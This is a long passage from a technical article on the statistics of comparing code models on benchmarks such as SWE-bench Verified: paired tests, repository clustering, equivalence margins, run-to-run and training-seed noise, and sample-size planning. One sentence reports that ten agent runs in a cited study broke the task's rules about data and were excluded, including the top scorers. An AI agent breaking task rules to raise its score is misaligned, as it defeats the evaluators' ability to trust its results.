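| True gap in BLEU | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
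|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% right, 2% wrong | 12% right, 1% wrong | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 33% right, 1% wrong | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 sentences, a true gap of two points usually went undetected. When the true gap was half a point, only 9% of the small test sets gave a significant result, and roughly two in nine of those results showed the worse model ahead. So when a test set is small and the true gap is tiny, even a significant result is poor evidence of which model is better.

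Koehn suggested that 100 sentences might be too few for the method, and Hearthstone has only 66 snippets. The percentages won't apply exactly to code, or even to other translation systems, because they depend on how similar the two systems are. But the method was generally conservative. Conclusions with a stated confidence of 90% to 94.9% were right 95% of the time.

### Why the methods agree on pass rates

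For pass rates, all these methods come down to nearly the same calculation, as Wang shows. Take the case in which A alone solves 12 tasks and B alone solves 22:

- The sign test tosses a coin for each of the 34 discordant tasks. B's lead, counted in tasks, then has a variance of 34 and a standard deviation of 5.83.
- The bootstrap redraws 500 tasks from a set in which 4.4% favor B and 2.4% favor A. The variance of the lead is 500 × (0.044 + 0.024 − 0.02²) = 33.8, for a standard deviation of 5.81.
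- The direct estimate is 500 × Var(d), which is the same 33.8.

B's lead of 10 tasks is therefore 1.71 or 1.72 standard deviations, depending on the method. The results differ because the sign test assumes that discordant tasks split evenly, while the other two methods use the observed split.

Approximate randomization, which randomly swaps the two models' results on each task, closely resembles the sign test. A swap changes nothing if both models passed or both failed. On a discordant task, where only one model passed, it reverses which model won. Each shuffle therefore amounts to one coin toss per discordant task, so with enough shuffles the p-value converges on that of the exact McNemar test.

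The p-values differ more than the standard deviations do, because wins come in whole numbers and the normal curve is smooth. For 12 wins against 22, the normal curve gives p = 0.09 and the exact test gives 0.12. For 2 against 12, the values are 0.007 and 0.013. The exact test is just as easy to run, so it is the better default. The library by Chandrahas uses it when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks. For 25 or more, it uses an approximation with a correction for whole numbers, which also gives 0.12 for 12 against 22.

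### Tasks that share a repository

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories, and a model that handles one Django issue well may handle others well too. The calculations so far do not account for this, because they treat the tasks as independent draws. Koehn found a strong effect of this kind in translation. One system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37 across blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 across sets of 300 sentences taken from throughout the collection.

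The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. Miller's version for a paired comparison is equivalent to

```
clustered standard error = (100 / n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² )
```

where d_ic is the difference between the models on task i of repository c, and d̄ is the average difference over all tasks. The inner sum adds up the deviations within one repository before squaring. If these deviations are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary paired standard error. If they mostly have the same sign, they accumulate and the standard error grows.

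Even the strongest case in the example, 2 against 12, may not be significant once tasks are grouped by repository. Suppose the 500 tasks come from ten repositories of 50 tasks each, and B's net lead in them is 8, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1 tasks. The average lead is one task per repository, so the deviations are 7, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1, −1, −2 and −2. Their squares sum to 62, so the standard error of the total lead is √62 ≈ 7.9 tasks, or 1.6 points instead of 0.74. The z-score drops from 2.7 to 1.3. Most of B's lead comes from a single repository, so it is weak evidence about how the models would compare on a new one.

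Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks, none of them for code. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats the same math questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large.

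For code, Qiu estimated how much of the variance in SWE-bench Verified results lies between repositories. The median over 129 submissions was 3.4%. That sounds negligible, but its effect grows with the number of tasks per repository. With m tasks from each repository and ρ for the share of variance between repositories, clustering multiplies the variance of a score by

```
1 + (m − 1)ρ
```

Twelve repositories of equal size would have about 42 tasks each, which would multiply the variance by 2.4 and the standard error by 1.5. The real repositories vary widely in size, so both factors are larger.

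This probably overstates the problem for a paired comparison. Much of the similarity between tasks in a repository is in their difficulty, which affects both models and largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. When Qiu adjusted for difficulty, the share of variance between repositories fell to 1.2%, which would make the standard error only about a fifth larger.

Allowing for related tasks changes the conclusion in some published comparisons but not in others. In another of Adkins and Trapaidze's experiments, one rule for choosing excerpts won 69 discordant tasks and the other won 41 (p = 0.0097), but a confidence interval that allows for shared repositories included zero. The intervals for their main results, including the one for Qwen3.6-27B, excluded zero. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) merged tasks from the same code change,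 which reduced 265 tasks to 254 groups. The top-scoring agent's leads over its three closest rivals were not significant before or after merging.

A clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters, and a dozen repositories is few. A bootstrap that resamples whole repositories has the same weakness. When Qiu tried this bootstrap on samples of 40 tasks, the 95% intervals covered the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and never with one.

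A cruder option is to count each repository as a single observation. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) did this for a treatment that raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 17.2 points. The treatment was ahead in six repositories, behind in none and tied in five. Six wins out of six give p = 0.031, which rose to 0.0625 after a correction for running six tests. This test can miss even a 17-point gap, so it is far too weak to detect a gap of one or two points.

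A claim about Python projects in general needs a standard error clustered by repository, but the ordinary paired standard error is fine for a claim about more tasks from these same 12 repositories.

### What overlapping intervals and non-significant results leave open

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. Many reports give these intervals, and readers often take overlap as proof that the models don't differ. In the example, A's 95% interval runs from 66.0 to 74.0 and B's from 68.1 to 75.9. The two overlap heavily however the discordant tasks split, even in the case where p is 0.013.

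The overlap rule would be too strict even for models tested on separate tasks. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the gap reaches 2 × 1.96 standard errors of a single score, but a gap of √2 × 1.96 standard errors is already significant. For scores around 70 on 500 tasks, these thresholds are 8 and 5.6 points. Pairing lowers the threshold for significance further, to about 1.5 points for the split of 2 against 12. Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference, so the rule's only error is to miss some significant differences. If only the separate intervals are available, Wang's finding that the paired standard error is about as large as that of one score suggests that checking whether B's score lies outside A's interval is a better rough test.

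A non-significant result does not show that two models are equal. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two neighboring entries in the top thirty. If that meant the neighbors were equal, all thirty entries would be equal, but 194 of the 435 possible pairs differ significantly, and 41 still do after a correction for the number of tests.

Results from small studies are especially easy to misread this way. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude on 15 tasks, three times each, with the repository's instruction files always present, sometimes present or absent. The pass rates were 55.6%, 55.6% and 53.3%, and the p-value was 1.000. With so few tasks, these results are still compatible with the files having a sizable benefit or harm.

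Equivalence testing is the standard way to show that two models perform about equally well. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin δ, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The evaluator then tests two hypotheses: that B is worse than A by at least δ, and that B is better by at least δ. If the data reject both at the 0.05 level, the evaluator can call the models equivalent within that margin. This procedure, known as TOST ("two one-sided tests"), amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and δ. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* requires this of the 95% interval, which is stricter.

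The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed, so the gap is zero and p is 1. The paired standard error is √36 / 500, or 1.2 points, and the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.97 to 1.97 points. The entries would just qualify as equivalent with a margin of two points, but not with a margin of one, because even this tie on 500 tasks does not rule out a true gap of one point. Liu and colleagues set no margin and do not claim equivalence.

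Two models can also be both significantly different and equivalent. Suppose the equivalence margin in the running example is four points. For 2 against 12, the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so B is better, but by too little to matter. For 40 against 50, the interval runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

The equivalence margin has to be set before the test, because it is always possible to find a wide enough margin afterward. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, sets equivalence bounds in advance and, when a test finds no change, also reports how large a change it could have missed. A comparison of code models can do the same with the 95% confidence interval. If, out of 500 tasks, only A solves 40 and only B solves 50, the interval shows that B may be up to 5.7 points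 better than A or up to 1.7 points worse.

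## Variation between runs and variation between tasks

In the comparisons so far, each model attempted each task once. A second run would have given somewhat different results, because a language model samples each token from a probability distribution. Wang calls this variation prediction noise. Data noise comes from which tasks, out of all those of the same kind, the benchmark happens to include. More runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise, so it helps to know which is larger before paying for more runs.

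### How the two kinds of noise add up

Let pᵢ be a model's long-run pass rate on task i, the share of its answers that would pass if it attempted the task endlessly. Let p be the average of pᵢ over all tasks. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single answer to a randomly drawn task into two parts:

```
p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
total    = data variance        + prediction variance
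```

Suppose a model always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half. It scores exactly 50% on every run, so all of its variance is data variance. If another model solves each task half the time, all of its variance is prediction variance, and its expected score would be the same on another set of such tasks. Both models score about 50% in a single run, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points on 500 tasks, so one run isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

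With n tasks and K answers to each, the standard error of the average score is

```
100 × √[ (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n ]
```

The same formula applies to the score gap between two models. Their prediction variances add because their answers to a task are independent. The data variance of the gap is the variance across tasks of the difference between their long-run pass rates. It is small if the same tasks are hard for both models, which is why a paired comparison helps.

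### Estimating both from repeated answers

In this example, two models answer each of five tasks four times. The share of passes on a task is q.

| Task | A passes | B passes | Difference in q, B − A | q(1 − q) for A | q(1 − q) for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
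| 5 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The obvious estimate of the gap's prediction variance is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175, and the obvious estimate of its data variance is the variance of the differences, 0.115. Both are biased, because four answers are too few to pin down q. On average, q(1 − q) is only (K − 1)/K of the true value, here three quarters. The differences have the opposite problem. Each one still contains some chance error from the answers behind it, which makes the tasks look more different than they are. Wang's estimators correct for both:

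```
prediction variance = K/(K − 1) × [average of q(1 − q) for A + the same for B]
data variance       = variance of the differences − prediction variance / K
```

In this example, the correction raises the prediction variance to 0.233 and lowers the data variance to 0.115 − 0.058 = 0.057, half its uncorrected value, while the total stays at 0.29. On 500 tasks with these variances, the standard error of the score gap would be 2.4 points with one answer per task, 1.5 with four, and 1.1 with an unlimited number.

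Adding tasks does not fix the bias, because it is the same on every task. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, using 1,000 answers per problem from each model as the ground truth. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimated data variance was typically off by 70%, even in resampled sets of 2,000 problems. The correction is needed only to separate the two kinds of noise. The uncorrected 0.115 is the right figure for the standard error of the four-answer averages.

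A cruder method is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the scores, but this wastes most of the data. In Wang's example of 100 tasks and five runs, the variance estimated from the five scores is about 500 times as variable as an estimate from the task-by-task results.

### How large each kind of noise is

Wang's finding that the paired standard error is about that of a single model's score can be written as

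```
Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p)
```

where p is the pass rate of either model, since the rule is meant for models with similar scores. Wang explains it with a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution of the long-run pass rates pᵢ. This distribution is U-shaped, so the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails most tasks, and a minority lie in between. It makes the prediction variance of one model exactly half of p(1 − p). If two models have the same pass rate on every task, the gap has no data variance, and their two prediction variances add up to p(1 − p).

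The rule overestimates the noise near the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For pass rates from 70.4% to 79.2%, the range of the top thirty entries, it implies that two neighboring entries disagree on 82 to 104 tasks, but Liu and colleagues found a median of 61. One likely reason is that every model fails certain tasks. Wang suggests treating these as tasks with a pass rate of zero.

The split between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about Python code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed the same. Wang found that at the more usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1, prediction noise in a paired comparison typically exceeds data noise. For pairs of finished models on MATH500, the standard error from data noise was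 less than half the standard error from prediction noise. It was about a sixth as large for two training runs that started from the same model and were compared on SWE-bench Verified.

When prediction noise dominates, averaging over several answers is very effective. In the SWE-bench Verified example, the lead of one training run over the other had a z-score of 1.7 with one answer per task. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5. For HumanEval, Wang gives approximate figures for two models that score around 50%:

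| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Comparing two models on the same tasks removes most of the data noise (variation between tasks), and averaging each model's scores over repeated runs removes the prediction noise (variation between runs). Each method leaves the other kind of noise in place. Even with both, a one-point lead on HumanEval is not significant.

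These patterns have exceptions. On multiple-choice benchmarks, models that do little better than guessing have noisier gaps than the rule predicts. The system SWE-Fixer stood out on SWE-bench Verified because one of its results came from applying a fixed filter to the answers from another, without generating new ones. Some Llama models gave more repeatable answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings. Wang's data all come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for text-similarity scores. Wang's analysis also leaves out the clustering of tasks by repository.

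Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much less benefit from repetition. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that varied most.

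This conflicts with Wang's results less than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, where prediction noise is lower. Their 14% also applies to the score of a single model, which keeps all of the variation in task difficulty. Even under Wang's Beta distribution, unlimited runs would narrow such an interval by only 29%. In a paired comparison, much of the variation in difficulty cancels, so prediction noise is a larger share of what remains. Even with five runs each and a paired bootstrap, 12 of 15 pairs of models with neighboring ranks did not differ significantly on 99 problems.

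Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs, mainly to measure the variance between runs and between tasks, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. In their data, more runs become worthwhile once adding a new problem uses more of the budget than generating about 3.5 answers.

### When the average is the wrong measure

Averaging over many answers gives a precise estimate of the pass rate, but the pass rate may not be what matters to the user. Wang gives an example in which, on every question, model A is right 60% of the time and model B 90%. If users can take the most common of many answers, both models will be right almost always, so B's 30-point lead disappears.

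In another example, B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while A solves each task on 10% of its attempts. B's average score is 50% and A's is 10%. But given enough attempts and a reliable way to pick out a correct answer, A solves every task and B still solves only half. This is fairly realistic for code, where a good test suite can check the answers. Training that makes a model more consistent and less varied can also produce this pattern.

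Averaging can also make a trivial gap significant. If model A solves each of 100 tasks 60% of the time and model B 61%, the gap measured from a single run has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to detect B's lead. With enough runs the lead becomes significant, and so would a lead of a tenth of a point. An evaluator who averages over many runs therefore needs a separate standard for how large a gap must be to matter, such as the margin in an equivalence test.

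### Repeated runs of coding agents

A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps inside a scaffold. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much these agents' scores vary from run to run on SWE-bench Verified. It covers three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for this kind of work) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds (nano-agent and R2E-Gym) and at two temperatures (its recommended setting and 0), giving 12 configurations. Each configuration was run ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

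Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. This range grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of variation. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least one point 64% of the time and by at least two points 35% of the time.

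The table compares each standard deviation with the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/500), which is how much identical runs would vary if all of the variance were prediction variance. The last column is the square of the ratio of standard deviation to standard error, which is the share of the total variance that is prediction variance.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation of runs | Binomial standard error | Share of variance |
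|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
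| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.63 |

The average share is 0.49, and Wang's Beta distribution predicts 0.5. The individual shares range from 0.18 to 0.94, but a variance estimated from ten runs has a typical error of 47%, which is enough to explain this spread. These data give little reason to think that some configurations are noisier than others. They also suggest a simple estimate for the standard deviation of a run, √(p(1 − p)/2n), which doesn't require repeated runs.

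The five-attempt results show how many tasks a model solves on some attempts but not others. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times, so 37% had mixed results. The share was 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. It was about 20% on the LeetCode problems of Zhou and colleagues, which fits their finding that repeated runs helped less.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

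Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs gave different answers even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token. The standard deviation was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting and was often higher, although the difference over all configurations is not quite significant (p is about 0.06 by a rough test).

Runs vary partly because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference is enough to change which one the model chooses. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab which concludes that changes in server load, and so in batch size, are the main reason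 nearly all language model services give varying answers.

When a model works as an agent, one changed token affects everything that follows, because the model reads its own earlier output at every step. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, both within about the first 1% of the run.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to look at the source code. The first run searched a single file and later broke the syntax by inserting its new method in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The example shows how runs can diverge, but one pair of runs isn't enough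 to prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure.

They expect longer tasks to increase the variation between runs. But if the results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score cannot exceed the binomial standard error, however long the agent works. On 500 tasks, that standard error is at most 2.24 points.

Temperature 0 can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent dropped from 31.4 to 20.4, while Devstral-2's stayed about the same. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 may therefore measure a weaker version of the model without reducing the noise.

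### How many runs a small gap requires

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs that each agent needs for 80% power at the 0.05 level. With σ for the standard deviation of a run:

```
runs per agent = 2 × [ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / gap ]²
```

| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
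| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. At the stricter 0.01 level with σ = 1.5, a two-point gap requires 14 runs and a one-point gap requires 53. The three values of σ are the lowest, median and highest in the experiments. Chance could explain most of that spread, so the middle column is probably the best guide for all of these agents. The entries of one or two runs assume that σ is already known, because so few runs are not enough to estimate it.

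These numbers cover only prediction noise, so they indicate whether B would beat A again on the same 500 tasks. Wang objects to using the variation between runs as the only error bar. The same objection applies to a training curve in which B stays ahead of A at every checkpoint, because every point on the curve comes from the same tasks.

The next table shows the standard error of the gap, in points, when σ is 1.5 and data noise is also included. The lower rows use the two ratios of data noise to prediction noise that Wang reports. The ratio of one half comes from math problems and is an upper figure, so the last row is only a rough guide for code.

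| Data noise | 1 run each | 9 runs | 36 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: only these 500 tasks matter | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| A sixth of prediction noise: two versions of one model | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Half of prediction noise: two different models | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With 36 runs each, a one-point gap is 2.8 standard errors in the first row, 2.0 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Repeated runs make it possible to study gaps of one or two points between two versions of the same model. For two different models, almost all of the benefit comes from the first ten runs or so, and only more tasks can reduce the remaining error.

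### Many runs of a single task

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran a single task many times, unlike a benchmark that runs each of its tasks once. In their task, an agent improves the training code of a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score is the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. They tested three scaffolds with two models each and ran every combination 52 times with the same settings.

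The average scores of the six combinations of model and scaffold spanned 0.95 points, while repeated runs of the same combination had a median standard deviation of 1.07 points. These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's rules about data, including the seven highest-scoring runs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two scaffolds with the same model using three runs of each, the weaker combination ranked higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They estimate that detecting the widest gap between scaffolds on a given model would take 39 to 113 runs of each scaffold, depending on the model.

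Larger differences were easier to establish. A bigger model from the same family scored 0.91 points higher on average, which was 7.1 standard errors. But with only one run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

They then scored the same finished programs on flights from the following year. The spread between the six combinations shrank from 0.95 to 0.21 points. One scaffold's gain from the bigger model exceeded another's by 3.3 standard errors on the original data, but by only 1.3 on the new data. Fifty-two runs had made the averages precise for one year's flights, but more runs would not have shown how much the gaps depended on that year. Because the study used only one task, its results don't show how the scaffolds would compare on other programming work.

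### Whether a benchmark is a sample at all

Some statisticians would leave out data noise. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out that anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling error. A model that always solves the same half of the problems will get the same score every time, so an error bar of 2.2 points describes variation that won't occur.

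A related objection is that nobody drew the tasks at random, so a standard error for "other tasks of the same kind" seems to assume a population that no one has defined. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent LeetCode problems and concede that treating these as a sample from a larger population is an idealization. SWE-bench Verified is a hand-checked selection of tasks from 12 repositories.

Ye considers the fixed list the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on it, but not for questions about a wider population of tasks, which need the larger error. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

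Wang replies that people rarely care about the particular questions, except in cases like the public driving test or a set of important unsolved problems. Otherwise a benchmark is meant to measure an ability, and a lead that depends on which tasks its makers happened to choose is weak evidence of greater ability.

Both sides are right about different claims. To support the claim that B reliably scores higher than A on SWE-bench Verified, an error bar only has to cover prediction noise. It must also cover data noise if the claim is that B is better at fixing Python bugs, and a product launch nearly always implies something like that. The benchmark's tasks were not randomly sampled, which is a problem for this broader claim but not a good reason to ignore data noise. A company's own code probably differs from the benchmark more than a new sample of tasks from the same 12 repositories would,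 so the usual standard error is probably too small, and leaving out data noise would make it even smaller.

If a model attempts 99 problems five times each, the common practice of treating the results as 495 independent answers gives an interval of the wrong width. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval was about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems and twice as wide as it should be for claims about the same 99.

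### Training the same model again

Training also involves chance, because it usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Someone choosing between two released models can ignore this, because the models will not change. But a claim that a new training method is better should hold when the models are retrained with different seeds.

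Testing a model on more tasks or running it more times does not average out the variation between training seeds, since a favorable seed can raise the results on many tasks at once. Averaging it out requires training more models with different seeds, which is expensive.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, varying only the random initial weights. The models averaged 11.9 on HumanEval, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The difference between two such models' scores would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

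The standard deviation between seeds on HumanEval, averaged over all of training, was 1.11 points. Madaan and colleagues describe such figures as well below the 95% confidence interval, which here is 3.98 points. That exaggerates the difference, because it compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. One standard error is 2.0 points.

The 1.75 points for the finished models may come from prediction noise rather than from training. At a score of 11.9 on 164 tasks, Wang's Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points from prediction noise alone. Wang also tested how often two models that differ only in their seed appear significantly different. This happened more often than the 5% expected by chance on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and less often than that on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. The effect of the seed therefore has to be measured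 for each benchmark.

Later papers that repeat the training of code models report standard deviations from under half a point to more than three points:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models with three seeds each and tested them on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contests. The standard deviation was 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion.
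- *To See is Not to Master* (2026) repeated both the creation of the training data and the training itself four times, and found standard deviations from 0.33 to 1.49 points. The method had roughly doubled one model's pass rate, from 23 to 48, so seed noise is no threat to that result.
- *Beyond pass@k* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters five times. For one training method, the standard deviation was 3.2 points on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and 2.8 on TACO, a set of contest problems.

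With a standard deviation of 3.2 points between training runs, even training each method five times would leave a standard error of 2 points on the gap between them. Averaging over benchmarks seems to help. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) trained a model twice at each of two sizes. The two runs' averages over all benchmarks differed by 0.61 points at one size and 0.35 at the other, but their scores on a single benchmark differed by up to 1.85 points. Outside code, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed, always took the most probable token, and found training variance about twice as large as the usual error bar suggested.

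If two methods are trained with the same seeds, their runs can be compared in pairs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) did this with three seeds. The new method gained 1.5 points on the hard part of BigCodeBench and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, and it was ahead with all three seeds on both. That is encouraging, but if the methods were equally good, one of them would still be ahead with all three seeds on a given benchmark a quarter of the time. On the other five benchmarks, the methods differed by at most 0.2 points.

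Other papers repeat only the evaluation. *CodeLift* (2026) trained each of its Qwen3 models once and gave every SWE-bench issue eight attempts. A few attempts are missing, but even if they had all gone against the new method, it would still lead by 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's confidence intervals cover the variation between issues but treat the trained models as fixed. They can support the claim that one of these models is better than another, but not that the method would win again after retraining. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, as they did for some of the smaller models above, a 2.3-point gap between two models trained once each would be 1.6 standard errors, even with no other noise.

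## The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

A comparison on 500 tasks with one run per model will usually miss a real one-point gap. Evaluators can calculate in advance the smallest gap they would probably detect, and use it to decide whether the comparison is worth running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this before commissioning any evaluation, and warns that a small pilot study can understate the noise.

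### How many tasks a gap requires

Let δ be the true gap and SE the paired standard error, both in points. The observed gap varies around δ with a typical error of SE, and it is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 SE. For 80% power, it must reach that threshold in 80% of repetitions. A normally distributed quantity stays above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time, so

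```
δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE
δ             = 2.80 × SE
```

Let V be the variance of the difference between the models on one task, with results scored 0 or 1. For n tasks, SE is 100 × √(V/n), which gives

```
smallest detectable gap = 280 × √(V / n)
tasks needed            = V × (280 / gap)²
```

A stricter significance level of 0.01 replaces 1.96 with 2.58, and 90% power replaces 0.84 with 1.28.

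With one run per model, V is about p(1 − p) by Wang's rule, or 0.21 at a pass rate of 70%. A benchmark of 500 tasks can then detect gaps of 5.7 points or more. Detecting a two-point gap takes about 4,100 tasks, and a one-point gap takes about 16,500, because halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks required. At a pass rate of 90%, detecting a one-point gap still takes about 7,100 tasks.

The smallest gap a benchmark can reliably detect is larger than the smallest observed gap that is significant. On 500 tasks, an observed gap of 4.0 points is just significant, but if the true gap is 4.0 points, about half of repetitions will miss the threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, therefore divides the number of tasks in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A just-significant result has a ratio of about one half.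 For a single pair of models, the ratio carries the same information as the p-value, but it also shows how much larger the benchmark should have been.

Sample-size calculators can mislead because many assume that the models attempt separate sets of tasks. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65 and 60, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needs 1,028 tasks, but three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala compared give 515 if the user multiplies their output by one minus the correlation. That output is a count for each of two separate groups, and the adjustment leaves out one model's share of the variance.

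### Several answers per task

Miller's version of the formula splits V into its sources:

```
V = ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B
```

Here ω² is the data variance of the gap, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per task.

Miller calculates the smallest detectable gap for 198 questions whose long-run pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. However, Miller sets ω² to 1/9, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, so the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8. The same error affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on needing 969 questions to detect a three-point gap with no prediction noise. The corrected number is 727, and a one-point gap would need about 6,500.

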